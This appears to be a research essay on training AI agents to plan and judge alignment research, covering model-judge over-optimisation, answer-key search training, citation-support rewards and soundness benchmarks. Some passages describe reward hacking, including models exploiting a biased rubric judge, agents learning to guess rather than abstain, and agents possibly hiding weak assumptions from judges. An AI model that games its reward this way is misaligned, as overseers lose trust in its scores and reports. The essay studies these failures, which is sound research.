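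$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y \mid x)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying each change in probability by the expert's score and adding up the results gives the change in the expert's average:

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\right]$$

So the expected improvement is proportional to the average product of the expert's score and the judge's advantage. It is positive when outputs that the judge scores highly also tend to get high scores from the expert.

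Suppose a model writes four experiment plans for the same proposal, each with equal probability. The expert scores them out of 100 and the judge out of 10. The judge's average is 6, so each plan's advantage is its judge score minus 6. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which for a single prompt changes the size of the result but not its sign.)

| Plan | Expert score | Judge score | Judge advantage | Expert score × advantage |
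|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 7 | 1 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| C | 40 | 5 | −1 | −40 |
| D | 30 | 4 | −2 | −60 |
| Average | 45 | 6 | 0 | **15** |

The average product is +15, so training on the judge's scores should help. With $\eta = 0.01$, the four probabilities move from 0.25 each to 0.2525, 0.255, 0.2475 and 0.245. The average expert score rises from 45 to 45.15, a gain of 0.01 × 15.

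The judge's one mistake was to rank plan B above plan A. This hardly matters at this stage, because the judge correctly ranks both above C and D. Now suppose training has nearly eliminated C and D, leaving A and B in equal numbers. The judge's average score is then 7.5, which gives A an advantage of −0.5 and B an advantage of +0.5. The average product is (60 × −0.5 + 50 × 0.5) / 2 = −2.5, so training with the same judge now makes the model worse. If training continues, the judge's average score rises from 7.5 towards 8 while the expert's falls from 55 towards 50.

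This is over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising with further training while real quality falls. In the example, the judge's scores for the plans never changed, but training removed the plans on which it agreed with the expert and left the two on which it didn't. The correlation between the judge's and the expert's scores fell from about 0.85 across all four plans to −1 across the remaining two. A high correlation on a model's early outputs can therefore be a poor guide to how long the judge will remain useful.

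The condition also bears on the claims of Bowkis and colleagues, who worried that performance on a proxy task might stop tracking performance on the true task in deployment. Here this happens during training, even with the same prompts and judge, because training changes which outputs the judge has to compare.

In practice the formula is too optimistic. Ye and Benton tested a version of it in separate runs, in which a small Qwen model learned to write short stories. The formula mostly predicted improvement, even when the expert's scores were falling. They suggest one reason is that gains and losses are asymmetric, since a model can collapse quite suddenly into incoherence, hallucination or excessive length. Among judges built in similar ways, those that agreed better with the expert at the start usually produced better results, but measuring that agreement cleanly took on the order of 1,000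 expert scores.

The formula also depends on the expert's scores being trustworthy. Suppose the true quality of plans A to D were 30, 40, 50 and 60, the reverse of what the expert believed. The average of true quality times advantage would then be −15. Training would make the plans worse while both the judge and the expert recorded steady improvement, so a team relying only on their scores would not notice the problem.

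### Training a model to plan alignment experiments

Ye and Benton also trained a model on a piece of alignment research, which few others have done. Their experiment assumes that experts can still judge a model's work but have time to read far less of it than training produces. It does not address tasks on which the experts themselves make mistakes.

The model being trained, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models. It received a short proposal for an empirical alignment project and had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The plan had to be detailed enough to follow exactly, take one full-time person about a week and fit within a budget of $30,000 a month. It also had to explain why this experiment would yield the most information in the least time. Ye and Benton took about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing from past rounds of two research programmes,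 the Anthropic Fellows Program and ML Alignment and Theory Scholars.

The expert was another model, Claude Opus 4.5. For each plan, it wrote a detailed report on strengths and weaknesses, then gave a score from 0 to 100. It was instructed to consider both taste in choosing experiments and the soundness of the plan. A score of 0 meant a plan that an uninformed outsider might write, 50 meant the level of a median alignment researcher, and 100 meant the level of a world-class one.

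Ye and Benton first trained Haiku directly on Opus's scores, using GRPO and up to roughly 100,000 graded plans. The average score rose by 18 points. Further training led to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs become nearly alike, so they stopped the run by hand based on how severe the collapse was. They treated the score at that point as the best achievable.

An 18-point gain would be a large step towards expert research planning if the scores were accurate. But they depend on Opus 4.5's estimate of where a median researcher would fall, and nobody carried out the plans to see how informative they were. The test proposals were new to Haiku, but the grader was the same one used in training. Haiku may have learned to choose more informative experiments, to supply the kind of detail and justification that Opus scores highly, or both. The experiment shows that training can bring Haiku's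 plans into closer agreement with Opus's judgments, but it cannot show that Haiku became better at research. How closely model judges agree with human alignment researchers is a separate empirical question.

The mode collapse also suggests that the expert's score missed something. A grader that scores one plan at a time can't detect that the plans are almost the same. Ye and Benton had to look at the outputs to decide when to stop.

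Ye and Benton use direct training as a benchmark for the less resource-intensive methods. They compare these methods by performance gap recovered (PGR), which here is the share of direct training's 18-point gain that each method achieved.

| Method | PGR | Approximate gain in points | Use of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training on Opus's scores | 100% by definition | 18 | Every training score |
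| Better instructions for Haiku, no change to its weights | 25% | 4.5 | Hundreds to thousands of gradings |
| Haiku as judge, with Opus's grading prompt | 39% | 7 | Occasional checks to find the best checkpoint |
| Haiku as judge, with rubrics | About 35% | 6 | About 30 times fewer gradings than direct training |
| Haiku as judge, fine-tuned on Opus's evaluations | 100% | 18 | About 10 times fewer gradings than direct training |

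The 39% result came from the simplest arrangement, in which an ordinary copy of Haiku judged the plans with the prompt written for Opus. The expert's scores rose and then fell, much as in the example with four plans. Ye and Benton had Opus evaluate the model every 50 to 100 training steps, stopped training once its scores began to fall, and kept the previous checkpoint. The judge's own scores would not have revealed the decline. The 39% figure is therefore the best result this judge could produce with outside help in deciding when to stop.

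Rubrics did not improve on that. Opus wrote each rubric after comparing its own evaluations of ten plans with Haiku's. Ye and Benton produced ten candidate rubrics, kept the three that agreed best with Opus on another 960 plans, and averaged their scores. After every 50 training steps, they checked for over-optimisation with about 100 new gradings, and they rewrote the rubrics once Opus's scores had clearly dropped. The model recovered about 35% of the gap over three rounds, nearly all of it in the first. Rubrics written separately for each proposal brought no improvement.

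In the short-story runs, by contrast, rubrics raised the PGR from 8% to 35%. The ordinary Qwen judge there was much weaker, and Ye and Benton suggest that more capable judges may gain less from explicit guidance. These results make it seem less likely that better written criteria alone will turn a deep-research reward into a good reward for alignment research. They are compatible with the results from DR Tulu and DeepRubric, because the rubrics in those studies mostly supplied facts about the question that the judge might otherwise have lacked, while Ye and Benton's were meant to convey an expert's taste.

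Fine-tuning worked much better, recovering the whole gap in both versions tested. Ye and Benton trained the Haiku judge to reproduce Opus's complete written evaluations, including the critique, deliberation and final score. In the heavier version, the judge trained on 6,000 evaluations at the start and another 3,000 after every 250 steps. The lighter version used half as many.

The short-story runs, in which Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert, help explain why. A judge trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained on the same amount of data, but with the full written evaluations, recovered the entire gap. The written reasons evidently contained information that the judge could apply to stories it had not seen. In a smaller version that Ye and Benton ran, a judge trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained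 on the same number of full evaluations.

They also restarted training from the original model with judges saved at different stages. Judges that had seen stories from later in training recovered the full gap, but the earliest judge, which had seen only stories from the untrained model, did not. A judge seems to need examples of a model's writing after the model has begun adapting to being judged. DR Tulu's rubric writer addresses a similar problem by adding criteria as the agent's behavior changes, but it has no expert evaluations to correct it.

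Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with the same data but different random seeds varied noticeably. The differences among 35%, 39% and 25% are therefore less certain than the gap between all three and the fine-tuned judge.

Cutting roughly 100,000 gradings to a tenth would still leave experts with about 10,000. If a human researcher spent half an hour on each plan, the grading would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, for a single task with 300 training proposals. Dropping the numerical scores would save some deliberation, but the researcher would still have to read and critique each plan.

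## Whether training to find checkable answers produces research judgment

An answer key costs much less than 10,000 expert gradings, so it would be useful if training agents to find known answers also taught them research judgment. This is more plausible for some parts of research than for others. Someone studying evaluation awareness, for example, has to find the relevant papers, extract facts from them, weigh conflicting evidence and choose what to investigate next. An answer-key reward affects each of these four abilities differently, though people often treat them as one skill.

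| Ability | Example | What an answer-key reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a document | Locating the paper that first measured the effect | Rewards it when the answer is hard to reach otherwise |
| Extracting a fact | Reading off how often a model mentioned being tested | Rewards it directly |
| Weighing conflicting evidence | Deciding between a positive result and a failed replication | Rewards it only if the training questions contain conflicts and the key depends on resolving them |
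| Choosing what to investigate | Deciding which experiment to run next, or whether to drop the topic | Nothing directly, because the developer supplies the question |

### The best case for transfer

Training could still improve the last two abilities indirectly. A hard search question may require reading dozens of pages, and the agent's first guess is often wrong, so it has to notice when a line of searching has failed and try another. It also reads widely, in sources of very uneven quality. These habits might help it choose experiments, which also involves giving up on ideas that aren't working. Any benefit would have to come through habits, because training does not directly teach the agent what the pages contain. Developers usually exclude retrieved text from the training update, as Jin and colleagues did.

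Skill at finding documents seems to carry over to new material. The search agent in *Harness-1* (2026) beat another search agent by 7.9 points on benchmarks related to its training data and by 17.0 points on unrelated ones.

Some training evidence also suggests transfer to open-ended work. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 2,234 short-answer questions and then had it write research reports. Rewarding correct answers alone raised its overall report score from 37.5 to 39.3 and its insight subscore from 28.9 to 31.7. Adding a reward for backing each step with a citation raised the overall score to 42.0. They conclude that short-answer questions are an effective proxy for open-ended research tasks. The results support the direction of the effect, but the 1.8-point gain from rewarding correct answers alone is small, and a model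 judge awarded the scores using rubrics.

In the same experiment, answer-only training also weakened the habits that transfer would depend on. The trained agent tended to answer from the last few clues in a question without checking the others. On a set of questions that all the agents could finish, it cited an average of 3.5 pages, compared with 3.8 before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the difficult BrowseComp benchmark from 12.2% to 16.0% at the context length used in training, but lowered it from 20.5% to 18.9% at twice that length.

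A toy experiment helps clarify when an agent learns to change its plan. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. If the key keeps failing, the lock has probably changed and the player should switch to a hammer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for winning. This raised the average probability of switching from 56% to 77% after two failures, when switching is the better choice, and lowered it from 22% to 10% after one failure, when it is better to try the key again.

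These are better decisions but less accurate statements of belief, since the correct probabilities that the lock had changed were 57% and 21%. An outcome reward reinforces acting well, but not reporting uncertainty accurately, which a researcher also has to do.

The experiment gives the optimistic view some support, because a model that learned to switch usually did so for all nine kinds of obstacle at once. But with the original training budget, models learned to switch only when switching was already reasonably common. When their original training data showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it even rarer. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 level. A search agent gets plenty of practice at replacing a bad query, which helps within the same run, but its training doesn't reward it for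 abandoning a research project after two disappointing weeks.

### Finding evidence without learning to weigh it

Yang, Zeng and Li's *EchoSpec* (2026) examined finding evidence and weighing it separately. They took questions whose answers appear in an identified Wikipedia passage, invented a false answer to each, and added up to eight paraphrased copies of the false claim to the searchable pages, leaving the correct passage available. Something similar could easily happen in alignment, where dozens of posts might repeat a striking result while a single paper reports that it failed to replicate.

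With eight copies, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the false answer on 61% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model with the Search-R1 recipe, the figure was 63% to 69%. Splitting the runs by whether the agent found the correct passage shows what training had changed:

| With eight false copies | Before training | After answer-key training |
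|---|---|---|
| Found the correct passage | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Gave the false answer after finding it | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Gave the false answer without finding it | 69.7% | 81.9% |

Training made the agent better at finding the evidence but barely changed how well it weighed what it found. It also made the agent more likely to believe the copies when it had found nothing else, which more than cancelled the benefit of better searching. The comparison is slightly rough because each column includes only the questions that version of the model had answered correctly without the copies.

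Answer-key training also taught the model to guess. When Yang and colleagues deleted the correct passage, the untrained model declined to answer 47% of the time, and trained versions did so only 3% to 14% of the time. The reward explains this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. An agent that is right with probability p should answer when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

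With λ = 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. Exact-match training sets λ to 0, so any guess that might be right beats admitting ignorance.

Both faults are at least partly fixable. Yang and colleagues built conflicts into the training questions. They sometimes copied a true claim, sometimes copied a false one, and sometimes edited or deleted the source. They also showed the model examples of searching beyond the copies and penalized it for wrong answers. The model then followed the false copies only 29% to 31% of the time. Training with an answer key can therefore teach a model to weigh conflicting sources, provided the developers know which passage is authoritative. Often no passage is authoritative when two competent experiments on evaluation awareness disagree.

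### Seven papers and 415 experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents can choose experiments. It gave six models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3) seven language-processing papers each from August and September 2026, recent enough that little follow-up work existed. For each paper, a model read the text and code, searched the literature and proposed five small experiments, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. One attempt produced nothing, which left 415 experiments.

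Each proposal, or registration, specified the method and a result that would count as a pass, such as a difference above 5 percentage points. The agent then estimated the probability of a pass and ranked its five experiments by how much each was worth pursuing. A separate model attempted every experiment, regardless of rank, and all but three produced a result. Three model auditors judged whether each experiment was sound and valuable, and two other judges searched for earlier work that had done the same thing.

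The auditors and judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. That is a high yield for experiments that cost a few dollars each, but reviewers considered only 73 of the 194 to be non-obvious ideas that went beyond the original paper. About two thirds of all 415 extended the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction.

To test whether the agents' research had improved their forecasts, Kanke gave the registrations to fresh copies of the same model, which saw the paper but not the code and could not search. The agents' forecasts had a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.192. This was 0.006 lower than the fresh copies' score, with a 95% interval on the difference of −0.021 to 0.009. Both did better than a forecast based only on how often experiments passed, which scored 0.240. The models could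 therefore predict results to some extent, but the agents' reading and searching did not measurably improve their forecasts.

The interval still allows a benefit of up to 0.021, nearly half of the agents' advantage over the base rate. The difference may also be small because each registration had to be complete enough for another model to carry out, and so gave that model most of what the agent had learned. A forecast also depends partly on how strict a test the agent set itself. Four agents ran essentially the same experiment on one paper, and reviewers read all four results as supporting the hypothesis, but the agent that had required 8 points instead of 5 recorded a failure.

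The agents' rankings were less impressive. An agent's top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points and an interval from −8 to 15. Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank them highly. Their top-ranked experiments were no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

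Even the 38% is hard to interpret, because every label came from a model. Two of the three auditors were also among the models under test, and the auditors tended to prefer obvious follow-ups too, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared preference. The auditors were reasonably good at catching mistakes, flagging 8 of 10 experiments with a planted defect and none of the originals. But noticing a defect is easier than knowing which experiment deserves a larger study. No human researchers did the same task.

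The main limitation for the question of transfer is that Kanke tested finished models and did not include a version without retrieval training. The agent and the fresh copy had the same weights, and therefore the same training, so comparing them measures what an agent gains from having searched. That gain could be small even if training to search had greatly improved the judgment of both.

Other tests of finished models also suggest that searching helps more with describing a field than with deciding what to do in it. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *RAP*, asked models whether research topics had gained or lost share among new papers. Search raised GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on recent changes by 20.3 points, from near chance, but when the stronger models forecast the next six months, it helped only a little or lowered their accuracy. On long engineering tasks, *OWE-Bench* (2026) found no measurable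 average benefit from web access. Of the 180 retrieved ideas that reached the final product, 132 also appeared in the same model's runs without web access. Results from real experiments may be more useful than further reading. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), knowledge from earlier experiments improved models' rankings of untried changes, sometimes by more than switching to a different model.

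### Beating experts when the problem is given

Current models may still have research judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight machine-learning problems, including one kind of alignment problem (making models resist adversarial prompts). The models and experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent implemented the experiments for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one GPU.

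They measure how much less computing a model needs than the best expert on each task to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 GPU-hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier for leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

This is strong evidence that models can choose good experiments for a fixed problem. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and a fast, reliable score, so the benchmark does not measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. When they withheld the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the human experts still had the score, so the comparison makes the models look worse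 than it should.

They also found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 submissions from models. The experts produced none either, so this reflects what the tasks call for more than a weakness of AI. A clearer weakness was judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

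### When nobody supplies the metric

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a metric. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The original authors graded the resulting papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

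The agents did well at the parts closest to deep research. Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also completed nearly all the engineering unaided. They did worse at deciding what their results meant. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist.

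The agents were also poor at weighing conflicting opinions. They could send drafts to several AI reviewers, and their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the study. Both agents gave too much weight to the one lenient reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

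Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failures. Newer models might well do better. But Opus 4.8 was already close to the best human experts in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84, so the ability to improve a given score was evidently not enough for open-ended research.

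### An experiment that would settle the question

These studies of finished models can't show whether retrieval training helped or hindered. To find out, a team could start with an open-weight model and make four versions that differ only in their training:

| Version | Further training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Shows what the model could already do |
| Search | Known answers, with a search tool | Tests retrieval-verified training |
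| No search | The same questions, reward and computing budget, without the tool | Separates learning to search from reinforcement learning in general |
| Research outcomes | Predicting which of two research ideas performed better | Checks that the test can detect an improvement |

Data for the last version already exists in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which trains 8-billion-parameter models on 11,488 pairs of ideas with known winners.

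Every version would then read the same new alignment papers, once with a search tool and once without. Each would rank a common pool of experiments and forecast their results, so that no version could look better by proposing easier experiments. Each would also propose its own. The team would run every experiment, and alignment researchers would grade the results without knowing which version had proposed each experiment.

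If the search-trained version made better forecasts and choices even without the tool, that would be good evidence that judgment had transferred. If it did better only with the tool, that would suggest it had become better at gathering information. If the version trained without search improved just as much, the improvement would be due to reinforcement learning in general. If training on research outcomes made no difference either, the test would probably be too insensitive to support any conclusion.

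The team would need to train each version several times, since identical set-ups in the toy puzzles often learned either everything or nothing. It would also need more papers than Kanke's seven. If results vary as much as they did there, distinguishing a Brier improvement of 0.01 from zero would take at least 16 papers. Testing three copies of each version on 16 papers, with and without search, would require 384 sets of five experiments. At Kanke's average of about $15 a set for a single agent, these would cost roughly $6,000. Training the models would add to this, but the alignment researchers' time for grading would probably be the scarcest resource.

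## Rewards for cited support and the soundness of an argument

Training on answer keys does little to teach an agent how to weigh evidence. A source-support reward, where a judge checks whether the cited documents support each claim, seems closer to what research needs. But a report's argument can be unsound even if every claim passes this check.

A document supports a claim if what it states gives a reader good reason to accept that claim. Support is a relation between a claim and a document, and it can hold even when the document is wrong. Soundness is a property of a whole argument, whose premises must be true and whose conclusion must follow from them. Conclusions in empirical research seldom follow with certainty, so the test there is whether the premises justify the conclusion as strongly as the author states it. An argument can have support without soundness, or soundness without support:

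| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A report cites a test in which a model cheated on impossible coding tasks, and concludes that the model sometimes cheats when it cannot succeed honestly. | A report accurately cites several honesty evaluations and concludes that the developer's next model is safe. |
| Not supported | An agent points out, for the first time, that a planned audit cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones. | A report cites an invented paper to show that honest models stay honest as they grow, and concludes that they need no further tests. |

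Source-support rewards such as DR Tulu's work best against invented papers, which match no document the agent retrieved. Citing a real source that does not support the claim is a separate problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search on one benchmark.

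A missing citation is weak evidence that a claim is false. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced 84.7% of the errors in one multi-agent system's final reports to the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of those errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

### Full marks for an unsound conclusion

Suppose an agent reports that a company's current model answered honestly in three evaluations, cites each one accurately, and concludes that the next model will be safe. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin that divides an argument into grounds, a claim, and a warrant, the step that entitles someone to move from the grounds to the claim. Here the grounds are the three results, and the fault is in the warrant. It would have to be that the next model will resemble the current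 one, that models behave in use as they do in tests, and that an honest model is a safe one. Neither the report nor its three sources establish any of this.

A per-claim citation reward does not check for a warrant. If the three cited sentences get full marks, the last one decides the reward under DR Tulu's 60:40 weighting of claim scores and matching citations:

| Last sentence | Judge's decision | Average claim score | Citation reward |
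|---|---|---|---|
| "The next model will be safe", no citation | Needs no source | 1 | 1 |
| The same | Needs a source | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The same, citing one of the evaluations | Source is relevant and partly supports it | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| "These tests leave the next model's safety open", no citation | Needs no source | 1 | 1 |

An uncited sentence gets full marks if the judge decides that it needs no source. Zhu and colleagues' judge prompt for DeepRubric exempts summaries of claims the report has already cited, and the judge can easily mistake an unsound conclusion for such a summary. Even if the judge decides that the conclusion needs a source, the agent can recover most of the lost marks by attaching an evaluation to it, without improving the reasoning.

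The cautious conclusion in the last row is correct, but its reward is no higher than that of the unsound conclusion in the first row. If two reports in a group differed only in that sentence, this reward would not lead GRPO to favor the sound one.

*DeepFact* (2026) documents similar errors in real deep-research reports, such as applying a global trend to a particular region without evidence that it holds there. An argument can also be unsound because a well-cited premise is false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), Pengyu Zhu, Li and colleagues gave finished agents credible but misleading documents, and the agents sometimes endorsed the false conclusions. Defences before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A source-support reward would not penalise a report for accurately repeating a misleading document.

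### What a new argument loses

Now suppose an agent reads a developer's plan to audit each new model and retrain it until it passes. The agent notices that every model released under this plan will have passed, whether or not it is safe. Bayes' rule shows why that matters:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsafe})}\times\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

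A released model is certain to have passed whether or not it is safe, so the pass doesn't change the odds that it is safe. Any extra confidence has to come from knowing what the retraining changed. This argument is useful, but if nobody has made it about this plan before, the agent has no source to cite for its central step.

If the agent sets out the argument in five sentences without citations, DR Tulu's citation reward is at most 0.6, because Shao and colleagues give a report with no citations zero for the matching part of the reward. The reward falls to 0.36 if the judge decides that two of the five sentences needed a source. A report that accurately restates published criticisms of audits can earn 1.

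The agent can avoid much of this penalty. In DR Tulu, one valid citation, perhaps to the developer's plan, restores the missing 0.4. DeepRubric is stricter and gives full marks only for at least six distinct sources spread across the report. Zhu and colleagues describe reasoning steps as exempt from citation, but the judge's instructions exempt only introductions, transitions, restatements and summaries. A new inference is none of these, so its score depends on how the judge interprets the instructions.

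The rubric may matter more than the citation reward. DeepRubric derives its criteria from documents retrieved before the agent starts work, so the criteria are unlikely to reward an argument that none of those documents contains. DR Tulu can add criteria based on the agent's reports, so it could in principle reward a new argument. These are inferences from how the rewards work, as neither project measured whether training made its agent less likely to offer new arguments.

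### Adding criteria for reasoning

A developer could respond by adding criteria about reasoning to the rubric, as both projects already do to some extent. The instructions to DR Tulu's rubric writer include a sample criterion against confusing correlation with causation, and some of DeepRubric's criteria concern reasoning. But Zhu and colleagues changed only facts in the altered reports they used for their test, so it is unknown how often these criteria would catch a bad inference.

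*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark whose criteria were written entirely by people. It has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, and took more than 2,800 hours of human work to build. One person drafted each question and its rubric, a second revised them, and a third gave a final review. All had strong science or engineering backgrounds but were not necessarily specialists in the topic. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and the scoring formula is the same as in DR Tulu's rubric reward.

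Among three commercial agents from 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's Deep Research 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Between 45% and 50% of the failures were in meeting requirements that the question left implicit or in synthesizing sources. The agents failed far less often on clear communication. Their scores fell as questions required longer chains of dependent steps.

Sharma and colleagues also report that Perplexity's citations were more accurate than Gemini's, at 90% against 81%, although Gemini cited more than three times as many sources. But Perplexity had the lower overall score. Two systems are too few to establish a general pattern, but they illustrate that citation accuracy is a poor substitute for the other qualities.

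These results make it plausible that rubrics can measure what citation checks miss. They are weaker evidence that rubrics measure soundness. An implicit requirement is a point that a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a treatment, so an agent can fail it by omitting context even if its inferences are sound. The synthesis criteria check whether a report connects its sources, but a report could connect them incorrectly. The study tested finished agents, so it cannot show whether training on such criteria would improve their reasoning.

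Human-written criteria are also expensive, and model-written criteria may not be an easy substitute. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand the human-written criteria, agreement between the judge and human graders fell by 15–20 points. DR Tulu and DeepRubric both rely on model-written criteria, but their models write them from retrieved documents, which is a different task from expanding human-written ones.

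Zhao and colleagues got better results with criteria tailored to each comparison. When people judged which of two reports had the better logic, pairs of annotators agreed 70% of the time without a rubric and 82% of the time with criteria a model had written for that pair of reports. So people can judge logical quality fairly consistently when they have specific criteria to apply.

Zhao and colleagues tested model judges by planting logical defects in reports and checking whether the judges still preferred the defective version. OpenAI's o3 was unusually likely to prefer it when the defect was in a warrant, apparently because it filled in the missing step itself. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example of this "gap-filling bias", in which a model's proof relied on an unstated rule. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it. In the honesty example, such a judge might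 supply the assumption that tests predict behaviour in use, and then approve the conclusion.

The effect of training against such a judge is less clear. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight training runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the judge's score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Gap-filling is different because it gives no bonus for leaving out a warrant. But the judge can criticise a weak warrant that a report states, so agents might still learn to leave their weakest assumptions unstated.

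### Judging a plan before anyone runs it

Soundness matters most when a mistake would be expensive, as when an agent decides which experiments to run. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge the soundness of a research proposal from its hypothesis and experimental plan. A proposal is sound in this sense if its experiments could adequately test its hypothesis, which is a narrower meaning than logicians give the word.

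Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores. They labeled a paper sound if its average soundness score was 3 or more and unsound if it was 2 or less, and dropped the rest. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and plan, staying close to the original wording and leaving out the results. Other models checked the extracts against the papers. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

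Twelve models judged every proposal, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject any plan that was not clearly rigorous.

| Model and prompt | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35.4% | 74.6% | 39.2 |
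| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 71.8% | 97.2% | 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% | 38.6 |

The bias towards approval is a serious problem for an agent that uses these verdicts to decide which plans to run. If half of all plans were unsound, about 45% of those approved under the standard prompt would also be unsound. The bias alone matters less for training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a bias that inflates every plan's reward equally does no harm. Training depends on the difference between the approval rates for sound and unsound plans, which the strict prompt did not increase on average. That difference might also be smaller in training, where the judge would compare several plans for the same question.

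The models detected gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Subtler flaws often did not change the verdict, even when the model had identified them. One proposal was for a more efficient method but included no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 identified this as an important omission but still approved the plan.

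Ho and colleagues tested an evaluator that retrieves related papers before scoring a proposal. Retrieval mainly made the evaluator stricter and did little to help it tell sound proposals from unsound ones. At its most balanced setting, it approved 73.3% of sound proposals and 65.7% of unsound ones, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was 5.7 points when models judged the same proposals directly under the standard prompt. This is some evidence that deep-research skills alone are not enough to judge soundness, though all these models predate the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

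### When experts disagree about the premises

The conference reviewers had seen the experimental results, which might have influenced their soundness scores. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

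The check also shows roughly how much experts disagree. The published percentages imply that the researchers and the reviewers agreed on about 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. Of the 119 that reviewers had rated sound, the researchers judged about 50 unsound. Some of this disagreement is due to the missing results, but the cases were also unusually clear, because Ho and colleagues had already removed papers with middling scores or divided reviewers. Applying the same filter to alignment research would remove many of the questions that most need a soundness reward.

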